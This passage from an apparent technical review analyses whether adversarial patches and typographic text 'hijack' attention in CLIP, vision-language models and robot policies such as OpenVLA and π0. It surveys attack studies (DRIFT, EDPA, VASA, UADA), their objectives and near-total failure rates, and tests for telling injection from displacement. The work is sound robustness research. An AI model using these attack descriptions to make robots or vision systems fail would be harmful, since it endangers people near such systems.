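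Massive activations don't identify sinks in every model either. In Gemma-4, the sinks' vectors were within a factor of two of the typical length. Of the six features Zhang and colleagues compared, only the alignment of a token's key with the text sink's key identified the sinks in every model that had them.

Some visual sinks carry useful content. In *To Sink or Not to Sink*, Luo, Fan and colleagues (2025) distinguished sinks that form inside the language model from high-norm tokens that come from the vision encoder. LLaVA-1.5-7B typically had three to five of these vision-encoder tokens per image, and each received about seven times as much weight as an ordinary image token. When the team passed such tokens through the language model in isolation, its output often named the main object, such as a cat or a person. This happened much less often with ordinary tokens.

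The team then tested models on 600 questions, giving them either only these sinks or only the other image tokens. Models given only the sinks did well on questions about the whole scene. Leaving the sinks out improved answers to questions about small details in crowded pictures. *Let ViT Speak* (2026) suggests, without testing it directly, that the first image token in its model similarly acts as both a sink and a summary of the picture.

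Luo and colleagues suspect that Kang's team mixed the two kinds of sink together. But they also report that encoder sinks have their massive activations in different entries (982, 2494 and 3263). Kang's definition would therefore count many encoder sinks as ordinary image tokens. If so, the redistribution gave them more weight, which could account for some of the reported gains.

### The dispute over attention as explanation

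Language researchers had argued about the same gap between weight and effect some years earlier. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) studied recurrent networks that read a text word by word and then combine the results with one attention layer. They reasoned that if attention explains a prediction, the weights should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and changing the weights should change the prediction.

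Jain and Wallace found that attention weights didn't reliably match a gradient-based measure of word importance, and that changing the weights didn't reliably change the prediction. On film reviews, the rank correlation between attention and importance averaged 0.37, where 1 means identical rankings. For one negative review, the model attended mostly to the word "waste", but other weights that put the attention on "was" left the prediction unchanged.

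The same paper's comparison with simpler models is relevant to premise 4. In those models, each word's vector held information about that word alone, and the correlation on film reviews was about 0.65. Recurrent networks mix information between neighbouring words, so the vectors around "waste" also contain evidence from that word, and attention can move to them without losing the evidence. Vision encoders mix information between patches in a similar way. If a patch takes weight from the mug's own tokens, nearby tokens may still hold copies of the evidence, though the patch may take weight from those as well.

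Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that a trained component of the model computes the attention weights, and that Jain and Wallace had detached the weights from that component by choosing new ones separately for each text. They also argued that finding other weights that give the same result does not refute the original weights, which can be one explanation among several.

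They also tested the learned weights by replacing them with equal ones. This barely hurt performance on three of the six tasks, so they judged that those tasks couldn't settle the dispute. On the remaining tasks, they gave the learned weights to a simple network that saw each word without its context. When predicting diabetes from hospital notes, this network had an F1 score (which runs from 0 to 1) of 0.75 with the learned weights, 0.40 with equal weights, and 0.50 with weights from a second model, trained to make the same predictions with different attention weights. The learned weights therefore held information about which words mattered. On another medical task, however, the weights from the second model worked just as well as the learned ones.

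*Staying True to Your Word* (2020) summarises further tests, by Serrano and Smith, which also found that attention weight is not a dependable sign of a word's effect. *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test* (2022) adds that a faithful measure must get the direction of an effect right as well as its size. Attention weights are never negative, so they cannot show whether a patch pushed the model towards an answer or away from it.

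Wiegreffe and Pinter's reply applies to some hijacking research more than others. A patch changes the weights through the model's own queries and keys, so it preserves the link they cared about, between the weights and the model that computes them. Knockouts and redistribution break that link, so their results call for more caution. The two sides agree more about what an attention map can establish than their papers' titles suggest. Heavy attention on a patch is a reason to suspect that it affected the output, but both sides would want a further test before concluding that it did.

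### A test for telling a hijack from a sink

Two features seem suitable for the test but do not decide it. The first is that a region draws attention whatever the user asks. Zhang and colleagues found that the set of visual sinks in late layers hardly changed when they replaced specific questions with a generic prompt, and *SAGE* (2026) reports that attention in early and final layers settles on nearly the same image regions for different prompts. But a patch built to match every query would behave the same way. The second feature is a key that points along the text sink's key. Such a key is also an effective way for a patch to attract every query, so it explains why a region receives attention weight but not what the region contributes.

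The difference is in the values and the output, which suggests running the patched image three times. The first run leaves the model unchanged. The second keeps all the attention weights but replaces the patch's values with those from the same region of the clean image, which removes the injected content but keeps the displacement. The third blocks the patch before the softmax, which removes both. If the model answers correctly on the clean image, the results distinguish the two effects as follows.

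| | Model left alone | Patch's values replaced | Patch blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless sink | Right | Right | Right |
| Hijack that needs injection | Wrong | Right | Right |
| Hijack by displacement alone | Wrong | Wrong | Right |
| Failure by another route | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |

In the earlier example, the token holding (4, 1) fits the second row when the sticker is misleading, and the token holding (0, 3) fits the third row with either sticker. The pattern in the last row would arise if the vision encoder had already spread the patch's content into other tokens, because blocking the patch would not remove the content from those tokens.

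Replacing the values with zero would be simpler, but zero may be an unusual value for the model. Zhang and colleagues had this problem with keys in Pixtral-12B. Removing a sink's component along the text sink's direction only halved its attention, because the other image keys pointed the opposite way. Moving the component to the median of the image keys removed the attention entirely. The edits should also change only the patch. *Beyond the Sink Token* (2026) reports that ordinary image and question tokens also have components along the sink's key direction, and that shrinking those components changes the balance between the image and the question. Editing every key along that direction would therefore disturb a balance that the test is meant to hold fixed.

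## Which heads and layers matter

Premise 5 is that capture happens in heads and layers that drive the output. Large models have hundreds of heads, and a patch could dominate most of them without changing the answer, or change the answer through only a few. Attention maps don't show which of these is happening, so researchers disable parts of the model and see how the output changes.

### What an average over heads hides

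Attention averaged over all heads can be a poor measure of how much a patch affects the answer. ViT-B has 144 heads, 12 in each of its 12 layers. Suppose the answer depends on only eight of them. A patch that takes 90% of the class token's attention in those eight heads and none in the other 136 averages 5%, so it would appear only faintly on a heat map. A second patch that takes 60% in the other 136 heads and none in those eight averages 57%, which looks like severe capture even though it doesn't change the answer.

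Averaging over queries causes a similar problem in the last layer. A vision transformer that classifies from the class token discards every other token's final vector, and OpenVLA predicts each action token from the final vector at a single position. In that layer, attention from the other queries has no effect on the prediction, yet it makes up most of a map averaged over all queries.

### Switching off links and heads

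The attention knockouts described earlier work by adding a mask $M$ to the scores before softmax:

$$\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d_k}} + M\right)V.$$

The entry $M_{ij}$ is $-\infty$ if query $i$ may not read token $j$, which makes the corresponding attention weight exactly zero. Otherwise, $M_{ij}$ is 0. In *From Vision to Language*, Testa, Wong and colleagues (2026) used the method on two video models. They blocked links in every layer at once and found that the models take in visual information mainly while processing the candidate answers.

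Blocking a single layer can miss a dependence, because the information may reach the output through another layer. In *VLA-Trace*, Shi, Ren and colleagues (2026) therefore blocked links in all layers, in single layers, and in windows of three, five or seven neighbouring layers. If the model fails when all layers are blocked but not when any single window is, the information can probably reach the output by many routes. A narrow window that makes the model fail when blocked on its own is a bottleneck.

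Head ablation removes a head's entire contribution, usually by setting its output to zero. This discards useful evidence along with any content from a patch, so ablating a captured head helps only if the head was doing more harm than good. A less drastic method keeps the head running but redirects its attention to a token that carries little information.

A large effect from any of these interventions means that the model needed the missing part. A small effect is harder to interpret, since other heads may carry the same content. Shi and colleagues add that a failure under knockout is not the same as a failure in ordinary use. They also note that other methods, such as restoring activations from a clean run, are needed to show that a route is sufficient.

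### The heads that read text in CLIP

The clearest evidence that an attack can work through a few heads comes from pictures containing misleading words. CLIP is a pair of networks, one for images and one for text, trained to match pictures with their captions. It classifies a picture by finding the label whose text vector lies closest to the picture's vector. If someone writes "goose" across a photograph of a cat, CLIP may label it "goose". Researchers call this a typographic attack, and it works without optimising any pixels.

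In *Dyslexify*, Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) looked for the heads responsible in open versions of CLIP. They first trained simple classifiers on the class token after each layer, one to identify the object and one to identify the written word. Information about the object built up gradually. The word was hard to recover in the first half of the layers but much easier in the second half, and the classifier identified it more than 99% of the time by the last layer. Attention layers added information about the word, while the layers between them tended to make it harder to recover.

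To find the individual heads, the team placed text along the bottom of 10,000 photographs and measured how much of each head's attention from the class token to the image fell on the text. In ViT-B, a few heads scored more than two standard deviations above the average, all in the second half of the model. The word became easy to recover only after those layers.

The team then went down the ranking, switching off each head's contribution to the class token in turn. They kept a head off only if this improved accuracy on pictures with misleading text, and they stopped before accuracy on ordinary pictures fell by one percentage point. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on 100 ImageNet classes and on a test of recognizing single words from a short list of candidates.

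| Model | Heads ablated | Misleading text, before | After | Ordinary pictures, before | After | Word reading, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 8 of 144 | 46.9 | 66.8 | 74.4 | 75.0 | 55.5 | 25.0 |
| ViT-L | 29 of 288 | 51.9 | 72.2 | 79.8 | 79.5 | 65.8 | 35.5 |
| ViT-H | 24 of 384 | 54.1 | 75.3 | 83.7 | 83.4 | 63.5 | 51.3 |
| ViT-G | 29 of 480 | 46.7 | 68.8 | 83.2 | 82.6 | 65.1 | 51.4 |
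| ViT-bigG | 26 of 576 | 61.9 | 78.6 | 85.1 | 84.7 | 74.8 | 54.5 |

Between 4.5% and 10.1% of the heads accounted for 60% to 73% of the accuracy lost to the text. Ablating these heads made word reading worse, as one would expect if the model uses them to read text. The selection also worked for a medical model. On one set of skin images, misleading words cut a melanoma classifier's accuracy from 84.1% to 62.1%, and ablating heads that the team had chosen on a different set raised it to 81.4%.

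Ablation did not remove all of the effect. When Hufe and colleagues instead detected the text and blurred it, accuracy was 2 to 11 points higher than with ablation. Blurring also hides part of the picture, so the gap probably reflects text content that other heads still passed on.

In the selected heads, the team also set the class token's attention weight on itself to a fixed value $\alpha$ and scaled its weights on the image to sum to $1-\alpha$. The higher they set $\alpha$, the less often the written word determined the model's prediction. The class token seems to act as an attention sink for these heads in normal operation. The highest-scoring ViT-B head put more weight on the image when it contained text, including watermarks in supposedly text-free pictures, and more on the class token otherwise.

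These results fit injection better than displacement. CLIP classified ordinary pictures almost as well without the selected heads, so it was not relying on them for evidence about the object. The written word can hardly have caused errors by displacing that evidence from them. It must have acted mainly through the content these heads passed on, though it may also have displaced evidence in other heads.

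### Choosing heads by weight or by content

The score in *Dyslexify* is a share of attention weight, which doesn't measure the content a head passes on. The same problem complicates premise 4. Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, object that a head can attend heavily to written text without passing on anything about the words. They suspect that ranking heads by weight picks up correlation more than cause.

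Their alternative looks at what each head outputs. For heads in the last fifth of the layers, they trained a sparse dictionary, a network that re-expresses the head's output as a few active features out of a large set. Let $a_j$ be the weight on token $j$ and $g_j$ the amount of a given feature in that token's value. The feature's strength is $b = \sum_j a_j g_j$, and it responds to a change in the attention score $s_j$ at the rate

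$$\frac{\partial b}{\partial s_j} = a_j\,(g_j - b).$$

More attention to a token strengthens the feature only if the token's value contains more of that feature than the head's current average. A text token with a large attention weight but average content therefore gets no credit. The first of the team's two scores measures how much of the positive credit goes to text. The second compares the pictures that activate a feature most, so it doesn't need the location of any text. Pictures that activate an object feature tend to look alike, while those that activate a text feature often have only writing in common.

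Liu and colleagues then made the class token attend only to itself in the selected heads. The table shows average accuracy over five sizes of CLIP. RTA-100, Disentangling and PAINT are existing sets of typographic attacks, many of which use sticky notes. For the last column, the team used an image generator to add signs, billboards and other lettering to ImageNet pictures.

| How the heads were chosen | Ordinary pictures | RTA-100 | Disentangling | PAINT | Edited ImageNet |
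|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No heads suppressed | 81.5 | 55.1 | 45.6 | 55.1 | 57.7 |
| By attention weight (*Dyslexify*) | 81.3 | 66.1 | 63.7 | 70.9 | 71.4 |
| By content, first score | 81.1 | 70.8 | 75.8 | 71.6 | 76.7 |
| By content, second score | 80.5 | 69.9 | 82.4 | 70.9 | 75.3 |

Choosing heads by content did better on three of the attack sets and about equally well on PAINT, which has only 110 pictures. This supports the criticism but doesn't prove it, because the two methods also suppress heads differently and choose them from different layers. The highest-scoring ViT-B head in *Dyslexify* is near the middle of the model, outside the range that Liu and colleagues searched.

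A more direct test compares each ranking with the effect of suppressing each head alone. The rank correlation was 0.57 in ViT-B and 0.35 in ViT-H for the first score, and 0.71 and 0.40 for the second. A simple gradient score that used no dictionary reached 0.65 and 0.40. The team did not include attention weight in this comparison. Even the content scores are only a moderate guide to which heads matter, and a weaker one in ViT-H, the larger model.

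The controls with random heads are more convincing. For each model, the team suppressed 20 random sets of late heads, each the same size as the set chosen using the second score. On average, suppressing random sets lowered accuracy under attack in three of the five models and raised it by at most 7.9 points in the other two, while suppressing the chosen heads raised it by 12.8 to 23.3 points. Random sets also lowered accuracy on ordinary pictures by 3.9 to 11.6 points, compared with at most 3.3 for the chosen heads. In the largest model, however, the best random set came within 0.2 points of the chosen heads.

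These heads seem to respond more to how writing looks than to what it means. Scrambled letters produced nearly the same head ranking as real words in ViT-B, and a similar one in ViT-H. In ViT-B, even a blank border worked about as well, so some of the heads may respond to borders in general. It is still unclear whether a patch that spells nothing could hijack attention through these heads.

Head selection mattered much less in full vision-language models. Suppressing the chosen heads in the vision encoder helped Gemma 3 and Qwen3-VL slightly and did not help InternVL3.5. In one comparison, suppressing random heads from the same layers worked as well on all but the hardest pictures. Hufe and colleagues had anticipated this difficulty. Their ablation protects only the class token, but models such as LLaVA also use the image tokens, which can carry text content into the language model.

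### Early and late layers in robot policies

Work on robot policies has mostly compared layers, not single heads. In *Look Before Acting*, Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested OpenVLA, π0 and their own QwenVLA-OFT on 1,500 recorded robot episodes. An object detector marked the robot arm, the object it was handling and the area where they met. The team set the tokens for those regions to zero at one layer and compared the resulting predicted action with the recorded one. In all three models, this raised the error most in early layers. In the deepest layers, zeroing all of these tokens made little difference.

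Luo, Chen and colleagues conclude that deep layers make too little use of the visual evidence. But part of the decline in damage with depth follows from the design of the test. Zeroing a token at layer 5 hides its content from every later layer, while zeroing it at layer 30 hides it from only the last few, so the damage would shrink with depth even if all layers used the image equally. The action tokens may also already hold the relevant visual information in their own vectors by the deep layers. In either case, a patch that takes attention weight from the task's image tokens only in the deepest layers should do these models little harm by displacing that evidence.

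Deep layers can use additional visual information. Feeding features from a second vision network into the last 16 layers of QwenVLA-OFT raised average success on ten simulated tasks from 69% to 83%. The second network also received a sharper image, so depth is not the only difference. When the second network's tokens were selected using the action tokens' attention, averaged over layers 4 to 19, success on four tasks was 88%. Using the attention map from a single layer instead gave 85% with layer 4, 69% with layer 8, 82.5% with layer 12 and 87.5% with layer 16. A map from one layer can evidently be a poor guide to the map from another.

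Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026), in *When Listening Becomes Easier*, measured which way each layer pushed the action. They trained policies on two tasks, each filmed from its own camera position, so that the viewpoint gave the task away. At test time they swapped the viewpoints, which left the instruction pointing to one task and the view to the other. Let $h$ be the average final vector of the action tokens, and let $c_{\text{task}}$ and $c_{\text{cue}}$ be its typical values in training for the instructed task and for the task that the viewpoint suggests. The action margin is

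$$m = \frac{\lVert h - c_{\text{task}}\rVert - \lVert h - c_{\text{cue}}\rVert}{\lVert c_{\text{task}} - c_{\text{cue}}\rVert}.$$

The margin is −1 when the vector matches the instructed task and +1 when it matches the viewpoint's task. Across 21 combinations of model and camera difference, the margin had a rank correlation of 0.83 with how often the robot attempted the wrong task.

The team then blocked the action tokens' links to the image, the instruction, the robot's state or one another, one layer at a time. They did this in π0, in the small open model SmolVLA, and in a version of SmolVLA with an older backbone. In all three, links to the image in early layers moved the action towards the viewpoint's task. In later layers, links to the instruction and among the action tokens could move it back. This correction was strongest in SmolVLA, which never followed the viewpoint in the tests,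 and weak or reversed in models prone to the shortcut.

Late layers can therefore still change what the robot does, even when they need little more information from the task's image tokens. A patch that drew attention weight away from the instruction in those layers might remove a correction the model depends on. Gerigk and colleagues did not test this, because their misleading cue was a change of viewpoint, which affected the whole image.

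### Where the knockouts stop a robot

Shi and colleagues measured whether robots controlled by π0.5 and OpenVLA could still finish their tasks after knockouts. They used LIBERO, a benchmark of simulated tabletop tasks in four suites, of which LIBERO-10 has the longest tasks. Some knockouts blocked links while the model built its representation of the images and the prompt, and others blocked them while the action tokens read that representation. The table gives success rates in percent, each from 200 episodes, when links were blocked in every layer.

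| Model | Blocked links | LIBERO-10 | Goal | Spatial | Object |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | None | 93.5 | 96.0 | 98.5 | 99.5 |
| π0.5 | Between image and text | 0.0 | 11.5 | 77.0 | 71.5 |
| π0.5 | From actions to text | 39.0 | 96.5 | 99.0 | 98.0 |
| π0.5 | From actions to image | 0.0 | 4.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| OpenVLA | None | 58.0 | 74.5 | 75.5 | 74.0 |
| OpenVLA | From prompt to image | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
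| OpenVLA | From actions to text | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| OpenVLA | From actions to image | 1.0 | 16.0 | 44.0 | 32.5 |

π0.5 needs direct attention from its action tokens to the image. OpenVLA can sometimes finish a task without that attention, presumably because its prompt tokens already contain information from the image. A map of attention from OpenVLA's action tokens to the image would not show any hijacking that happened earlier, when the prompt tokens attended to the image.

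Blocking only the words of the instruction lowered π0.5's average score over the four suites by 1.3 points. Blocking all the text, which also includes a start token and a newline, lowered it by about 14. The start token often serves as an attention sink, so some of the larger drop may come from losing the sink rather than the language.

Blocking more attention links can improve performance. When Shi and colleagues blocked attention between image and text in π0.5, success on LIBERO-10 fell to zero. When they also blocked attention from the actions to the text, it rose to 71.5%. Text processed without access to the image may disrupt action prediction, while the familiar scene alone is often enough to act on. These results show that one cannot predict the combined effect of knockouts by adding up their separate effects.

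The narrower knockouts showed which layers the models depend on. On LIBERO-10, blocking the image at π0.5's most vulnerable layer reduced the success rate to 4%, while blocking the text made little difference at any layer. OpenVLA was vulnerable over wider ranges of layers. Stopping the actions from attending to the text, or the prompt from attending to the image, reduced success to zero at several depths. A bottleneck like π0.5's would also produce the pattern that Luo, Chen and colleagues saw in other models, because removing visual evidence hurts performance before the actions have attended to it and matters little afterwards.

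Attention maps barely showed these differences. On LIBERO-10, the image token that received the most attention was on the robot or a task object in 96% of steps for OpenVLA and 63% for π0.5. Cutting the actions off from the image stopped both models almost completely.

### Two routes from instruction to action

A link that looks unimportant on familiar tasks may matter a lot when the scene changes. *Seeing Is Not Reaching* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied what robots do when someone moves the object they should pick up. Six policies mostly reached for where the object had been in training. In π0.5, attention from the object's name followed the object to its new position, but the arm usually went to its old position.

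The instruction can reach π0.5's actions through the image tokens, which attend to it and pass the result on, or directly, when the action tokens attend to it. The team blocked each route across all layers and heads in 200 episodes with moved objects. The robot reached the moved object 29 times with neither route blocked, 64 times with the direct route blocked, and never with the route through the image tokens blocked. The route through the image tokens was carrying the object's current position, while the direct route was pulling the arm back to the old one.

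In the original scenes, the robot still reached the object in 199 of 200 episodes when the direct route was blocked. Someone running a knockout study on only those scenes would have concluded that the route hardly matters. Similarly, heads that hardly matter for clean images may matter once a patch is added, and vice versa.

Zhang, Li and colleagues also estimated each route's effect on the predicted movement, then amplified the effect of object names read by the main camera's image tokens and subtracted the direct route's effect. Success rose from 16.6% to 40.8% on one set of tasks with moved objects, but fell from 96.7% to 95.2% on the original tasks. Strengthening a route and seeing the expected improvement is better evidence of its role than a knockout alone.

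When the team blocked the direct route, the robot reached the moved object more than twice as often, but the action tokens' attention to that object hardly changed. The links that mattered ran from action tokens and image tokens to words. In π0.5, a single softmax divides each image token's attention between the instruction and the rest of the image. A patch could therefore in principle draw that attention away from the object's name, and a map of attention from actions to the image would not show it.

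### The layers that attack papers choose

Attack papers often target the last layers or show attention maps from them. Exceptions include Attention-Fool, which targeted the first layer of DETR's encoder, and EDPA, a patch attack on robot policies, whose maps cover both the first and last layers.

Which layers matter depends on whether the patch displaces image evidence or injects misleading content. The masking results of Luo, Chen and colleagues suggest that displacing image evidence in the last layers would hardly affect OpenVLA or π0. If displacement causes the failure, the patch should capture attention earlier, while the model is still gathering that evidence. Injection can happen later, since CLIP's text-reading heads are in the second half of the model and can still change the answer. Masking late layers only removes evidence, so it doesn't test the effect of adding misleading content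 there. High attention to the patch in the last layer is therefore weak evidence that displacement caused the failure, even if every head in that layer shows it.

The head ablations also don't establish which heads matter for adversarial patches. Hufe et al. and Liu et al. suppressed heads while misleading text was in the picture, which is the right kind of test, but neither used an optimised patch. The robot studies described here blocked links or removed tokens without a patch present. Lovisotto et al. came closest by replacing the patch's main token in DETR with a clean one, which restored most of the model's precision but affected every head at once.

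Written words may also be unusually easy to trace to particular heads. CLIP's training on captions gave it heads that specialise in reading, and an attacker who writes on a picture uses those same heads every time. An optimised patch could instead spread its effect over many heads or use different ones in each model. One could test this by ablating the heads that attend most to the patch, on patched images, and comparing the result with ablating the same number of random heads from the same layers.

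## Evidence from robot policies

Small patches can make robots fail almost every time, and several teams attribute this to the patch capturing the model's attention. The failures are clear, but the evidence for this explanation is much weaker. Of the studies discussed below, only one quantifies the attention its patch receives, and only for one word in one task. The others rely on heat maps.

### Why control is a hard case

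A robot picking up a mug must locate the mug and its own gripper, which may both occupy only a small part of the image. Shi and colleagues compared attention with the regions that a simulator marked as relevant to the task. Over whole episodes, 59% of the attention from OpenVLA's action tokens to the image fell on those regions, compared with 63% for π0.5. A patch could do a lot of damage by drawing attention away from the few image tokens in these regions, but much of the attention it draws could also come from the rest of the scene.

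Control also runs in a loop, where each movement changes what the camera sees next. An early mistake can therefore put the robot in a position that its training never covered, but a robot that drifts slightly off course may also correct itself at the next step.

Attention is harder to interpret once a patched robot has left its normal path, because it then sees a different scene from an unpatched robot, and its attention may differ for that reason alone. *DTP* (2026) found that, with no attacker present, three robot models gave more attention to unimportant regions in failed episodes than in successful ones. Misplaced attention may have caused those failures, but a robot may also attend to the wrong things because it has already missed its target object. The fairest comparison between patched and unpatched robots uses the first few images after the patch appears, before their paths diverge.

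Most of the evidence comes from the LIBERO simulator. *LIBERO* (2023) introduced it to study how robots carry knowledge from one task to the next, and attack studies now use it as a standard test. They use four suites of ten tasks each. In Spatial, the robot always puts a bowl on a plate, but the bowl's position relative to other objects varies. In Object, the robot picks up a different item in each task. In Goal, the objects and layout stay the same, but what the robot must do with them changes. Long, also called LIBERO-10, has longer tasks.

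An episode fails if the robot hasn't finished within a step limit. Xiaofei Wang, Mingliang Han and colleagues (2026), in *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*, allow 220 steps for Spatial and 520 for Long. Suppose a policy makes a decision from its camera images every five steps, and a patch makes 1% of those decisions unrecoverable. A robot that used all its steps would then succeed 64% of the time in Spatial and 35% in Long. The same effect on each decision can therefore produce very different failure rates, depending on how long the episodes are.

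### A patch on the gripper

DRIFT, Tae and Lee's attack on π0, optimizes a patch to change the direction of the first of π0's ten refinement steps, not to attract attention. Averaged over the four suites, the small square on the gripper made π0 fail 99.8% of the tasks it could otherwise solve. A random patch of the same size made it fail only 3.7%, so covering part of the gripper can't explain the failures. On the newer π0.5, a patch with four times the area caused failure on 99.3% of solvable tasks, compared with 6.5% for a random one.

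DRIFT changed π0's individual actions modestly, moving them on average by 8.5% of the largest possible deviation from what the policy would have done with the same observation and no patch. A random patch moved them by 3.6%. Failures went from rare with the random patch to nearly certain with DRIFT, although the average error only slightly more than doubled. The failure rate is therefore a poor measure of how strongly a patch affects any one decision.

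Tae and Lee then measured attention in one Spatial task, in which the robot had to pick up a black bowl and put it on a plate. They looked at how attention from the word "bowl" in the instruction was spread over the wrist camera's 256 image tokens. The patch region covered nine of those tokens, or 3.5%. It received 1.7% of the attention without the patch and 28% to 33% with it, across three early steps of the failed episode.

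The region clearly captured attention, and it did so without extreme scores. If every head behaved alike, the region's scores would have had to rise by only 3.1 to 3.3 relative to those of the other tokens. Veličković and colleagues found a much larger average gap, about 5.7, between the highest and lowest scores in language models reading ordinary text.

The shrink factor from the second section gives the corresponding loss. If the other tokens' scores stayed the same, each would keep

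$$\frac{1-0.28}{1-0.017} \approx 0.73 \quad\text{to}\quad \frac{1-0.33}{1-0.017} \approx 0.68$$

of its former weight, a loss of about 27% to 32%. The bowl's own image tokens would still have more than two thirds of the weight they had before. That is much less than the near-total loss that the phrase "attention hijacking" suggests, although a modest loss could still matter if the decision was close.

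Even this figure may be too high, because it is calculated as if the word "bowl" attended only to the wrist camera's tokens. The word also attends to the other camera's tokens and to the rest of the instruction. Suppose the wrist camera's tokens received 20% of the word's total attention before the patch appeared. If the patch's share of the attention to that camera then rose to 30%, every other token's weight would fall by only about 7.5%.

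On the other hand, the average over heads and layers could hide heads in which the patch takes much more of the attention. The average would also be 30% if the patch took all the attention in about 29% of the heads and the others didn't change. The bowl's tokens would then get no attention in the captured heads, which might be the ones that matter for the task. Tae and Lee measured attention on only one task and did not repeat the measurement with a random patch, so it's unclear how much of the rise a random patch would also cause.

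The measurement also concerns a word's attention, while the robot's movements come from action tokens. In the knockouts by Shi and colleagues, π0.5's action tokens hardly needed the text on Spatial tasks. If π0 works the same way, the information the word "bowl" gets from the image would affect the arm mainly through image tokens that attend to the word.

In episodes from five Spatial tasks, the patched policy started closing the gripper after 3.8 steps on average, and always within seven. The unpatched policy waited until about step 46, when it had reached the bowl. The patched arm then moved about 41 centimetres further on average, but the closest it got to the object was 18.6 centimetres on average. Tae and Lee call this a phantom grasp.

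Since π0 processed new camera images every five steps, the failure began with the first or second decision, before small errors had much time to build up. Losing track of the bowl could make a robot miss it, but doesn't obviously explain why the gripper closes at once. A false sign that an object is already within reach would better explain this, though Tae and Lee did not test for one.

### What the heat maps show

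*Model-Agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Xu, Koh and colleagues, 2025) introduces EDPA, an attack that optimizes a patch to change the image tokens the vision encoder produces and how closely they match the words of the instruction. Its objective doesn't include attention either. The objective covers every image token, including those outside the patch, so the attack can alter the mug's own tokens before the language model attends to anything.

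Xu and colleagues placed patches in the top left corner of OpenVLA's input image and mapped the attention from words to the image, averaged over heads. Without a patch, attention from the words went to the robot arm and other prominent objects. A patch of random noise changed this little. With an EDPA patch, attention shifted sharply from the arm and objects to the patch in both the first and last layers.

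The first-layer maps are the more informative. OpenVLA's words come after the image in the sequence, and in the first layer a word's query depends only on the word and its position, so the patch cannot have changed it. Any shift in attention there must come from the image tokens' keys, as the second premise requires. The patch also captures attention early, while OpenVLA is still drawing information from the image. However, the maps show only a few words and give no totals for the patch, the objects or the text, so they can't show how much weight the objects lost in the full softmax.

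The main part of Yin and Zhang's attack, VASA, directly rewards attention to the patch by raising the average weight that action queries give it in selected heads of the late layers. Two other parts disrupt the image features and their match with the instruction. In their maps of OpenVLA's final layers, attention was concentrated on the patch from the first step to the end of the episode, with little left on the gripper or the target. With a random patch, attention stayed on the relevant regions.

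The maps confirm that the patch attracts late-layer attention, which is unsurprising because it was optimised to do so. But they are again pictures without measured attention mass, and they come from layers where losing image evidence seems to do OpenVLA little harm. The lasting fixation, which Yin and Zhang call "attention stickiness", may occur because OpenVLA chooses each action from a single camera image. A patch that stays in view can then capture attention afresh each time, without attention becoming trapped.

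### Failures without an optimised patch

In both studies, the heat maps for random patches look normal, even though random patches greatly impaired OpenVLA. Other teams found random patches nearly harmless.

Taowen Wang, Cheng Han and colleagues (2024), one of those teams, made the first study of patches on OpenVLA in *Exploring the Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*. Their strongest attack, UADA, aims to push the robot's actions as far as possible from the correct ones. Fu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *VLA-Hijack*, later tried to make the model mistake the patch for the robot's own arm. The table gives average failure rates, in percent, over the four LIBERO suites. Tae and Lee's figures are converted from the share of solvable tasks that each patch caused to fail.

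| Study | Model | No patch | Random patch | Study's own optimised patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taowen Wang and colleagues | OpenVLA | 23.5 | 28.3 | 100 |
| Fu, Jiang and colleagues | OpenVLA | 25.6 | 31.9 | 99.9 |
| Xu and colleagues | OpenVLA | 25.3 | 46.7 | 100 |
| Yin and Zhang | OpenVLA | 23.2 | 49.5 | 100 |
| Xu and colleagues | OpenVLA-OFT | 2.8 | 14.3 | 64.8 |
| Yin and Zhang | OpenVLA-OFT | 3.2 | 19.7 | 97.7 |
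| Xu and colleagues | π0 | 14.7 | 19.4 | 46.1 |
| Yin and Zhang | π0 | 14.5 | 19.2 | 62.6 |
| Tae and Lee | π0 | 5.0 | 8.4 | 99.8 |
| Tae and Lee | π0.5 | 2.7 | 9.0 | 99.3 |

OpenVLA-OFT is a version of OpenVLA with improved fine-tuning and, in these tests, a second camera on the wrist. Failure rates differ widely between suites, which the averages don't show. Under VASA, π0 failed in 48.8% of Spatial episodes and 80.2% of Long ones, but it already failed in 42% of Long episodes with no patch.

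A random patch raised OpenVLA's failure rate by 5 to 26 points, depending on the study. Patch size is unlikely to explain the difference, because the first three studies in the table all used patches covering about 5% of the picture. Placement is a more likely explanation, because Taowen Wang and colleagues chose positions where the patch would not hide the robot or any objects, while Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their patches may sometimes have covered important objects. The harm from random noise also varied between tasks in Taowen Wang's study, with a standard deviation of 24 points across the Spatial tasks.

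*Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift* (2026) reports that covering part of the view reduced OpenVLA's successes from 57 to 17 in 100 episodes across five LIBERO-10 tasks. Covering an object removes its pixels, so the evidence is lost before attention is involved. None of these studies tested random patches at a range of controlled positions, so placement is a likely explanation but not an established one.

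The content of a patch matters as well as how much attention it receives, even without optimisation. When Fu, Jiang and colleagues used a plain picture of a robot arm as a patch, OpenVLA failed in 50% of episodes, compared with 32% for random noise. They and two of the other teams noticed that optimised patches often end up looking like parts of a robot arm. Taowen Wang and colleagues suspect that training on one robot from limited camera angles biases the model towards the arm's appearance. Xu and colleagues propose that the vision encoder overfits to robot arms. Fu, Jiang and colleagues argue that a policy has to locate its own arm before it can plan a movement, so a false arm gives it the wrong starting point.

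Fu, Jiang and colleagues also show an attention map for a UADA patch, in which attention is split between the patch and the real arm. Even so, one version of UADA made OpenVLA fail in 92% to 100% of episodes in every test suite. If the map is typical, a patch can cause almost complete failure without taking most of the attention from the arm.

### Patch size and printed patches

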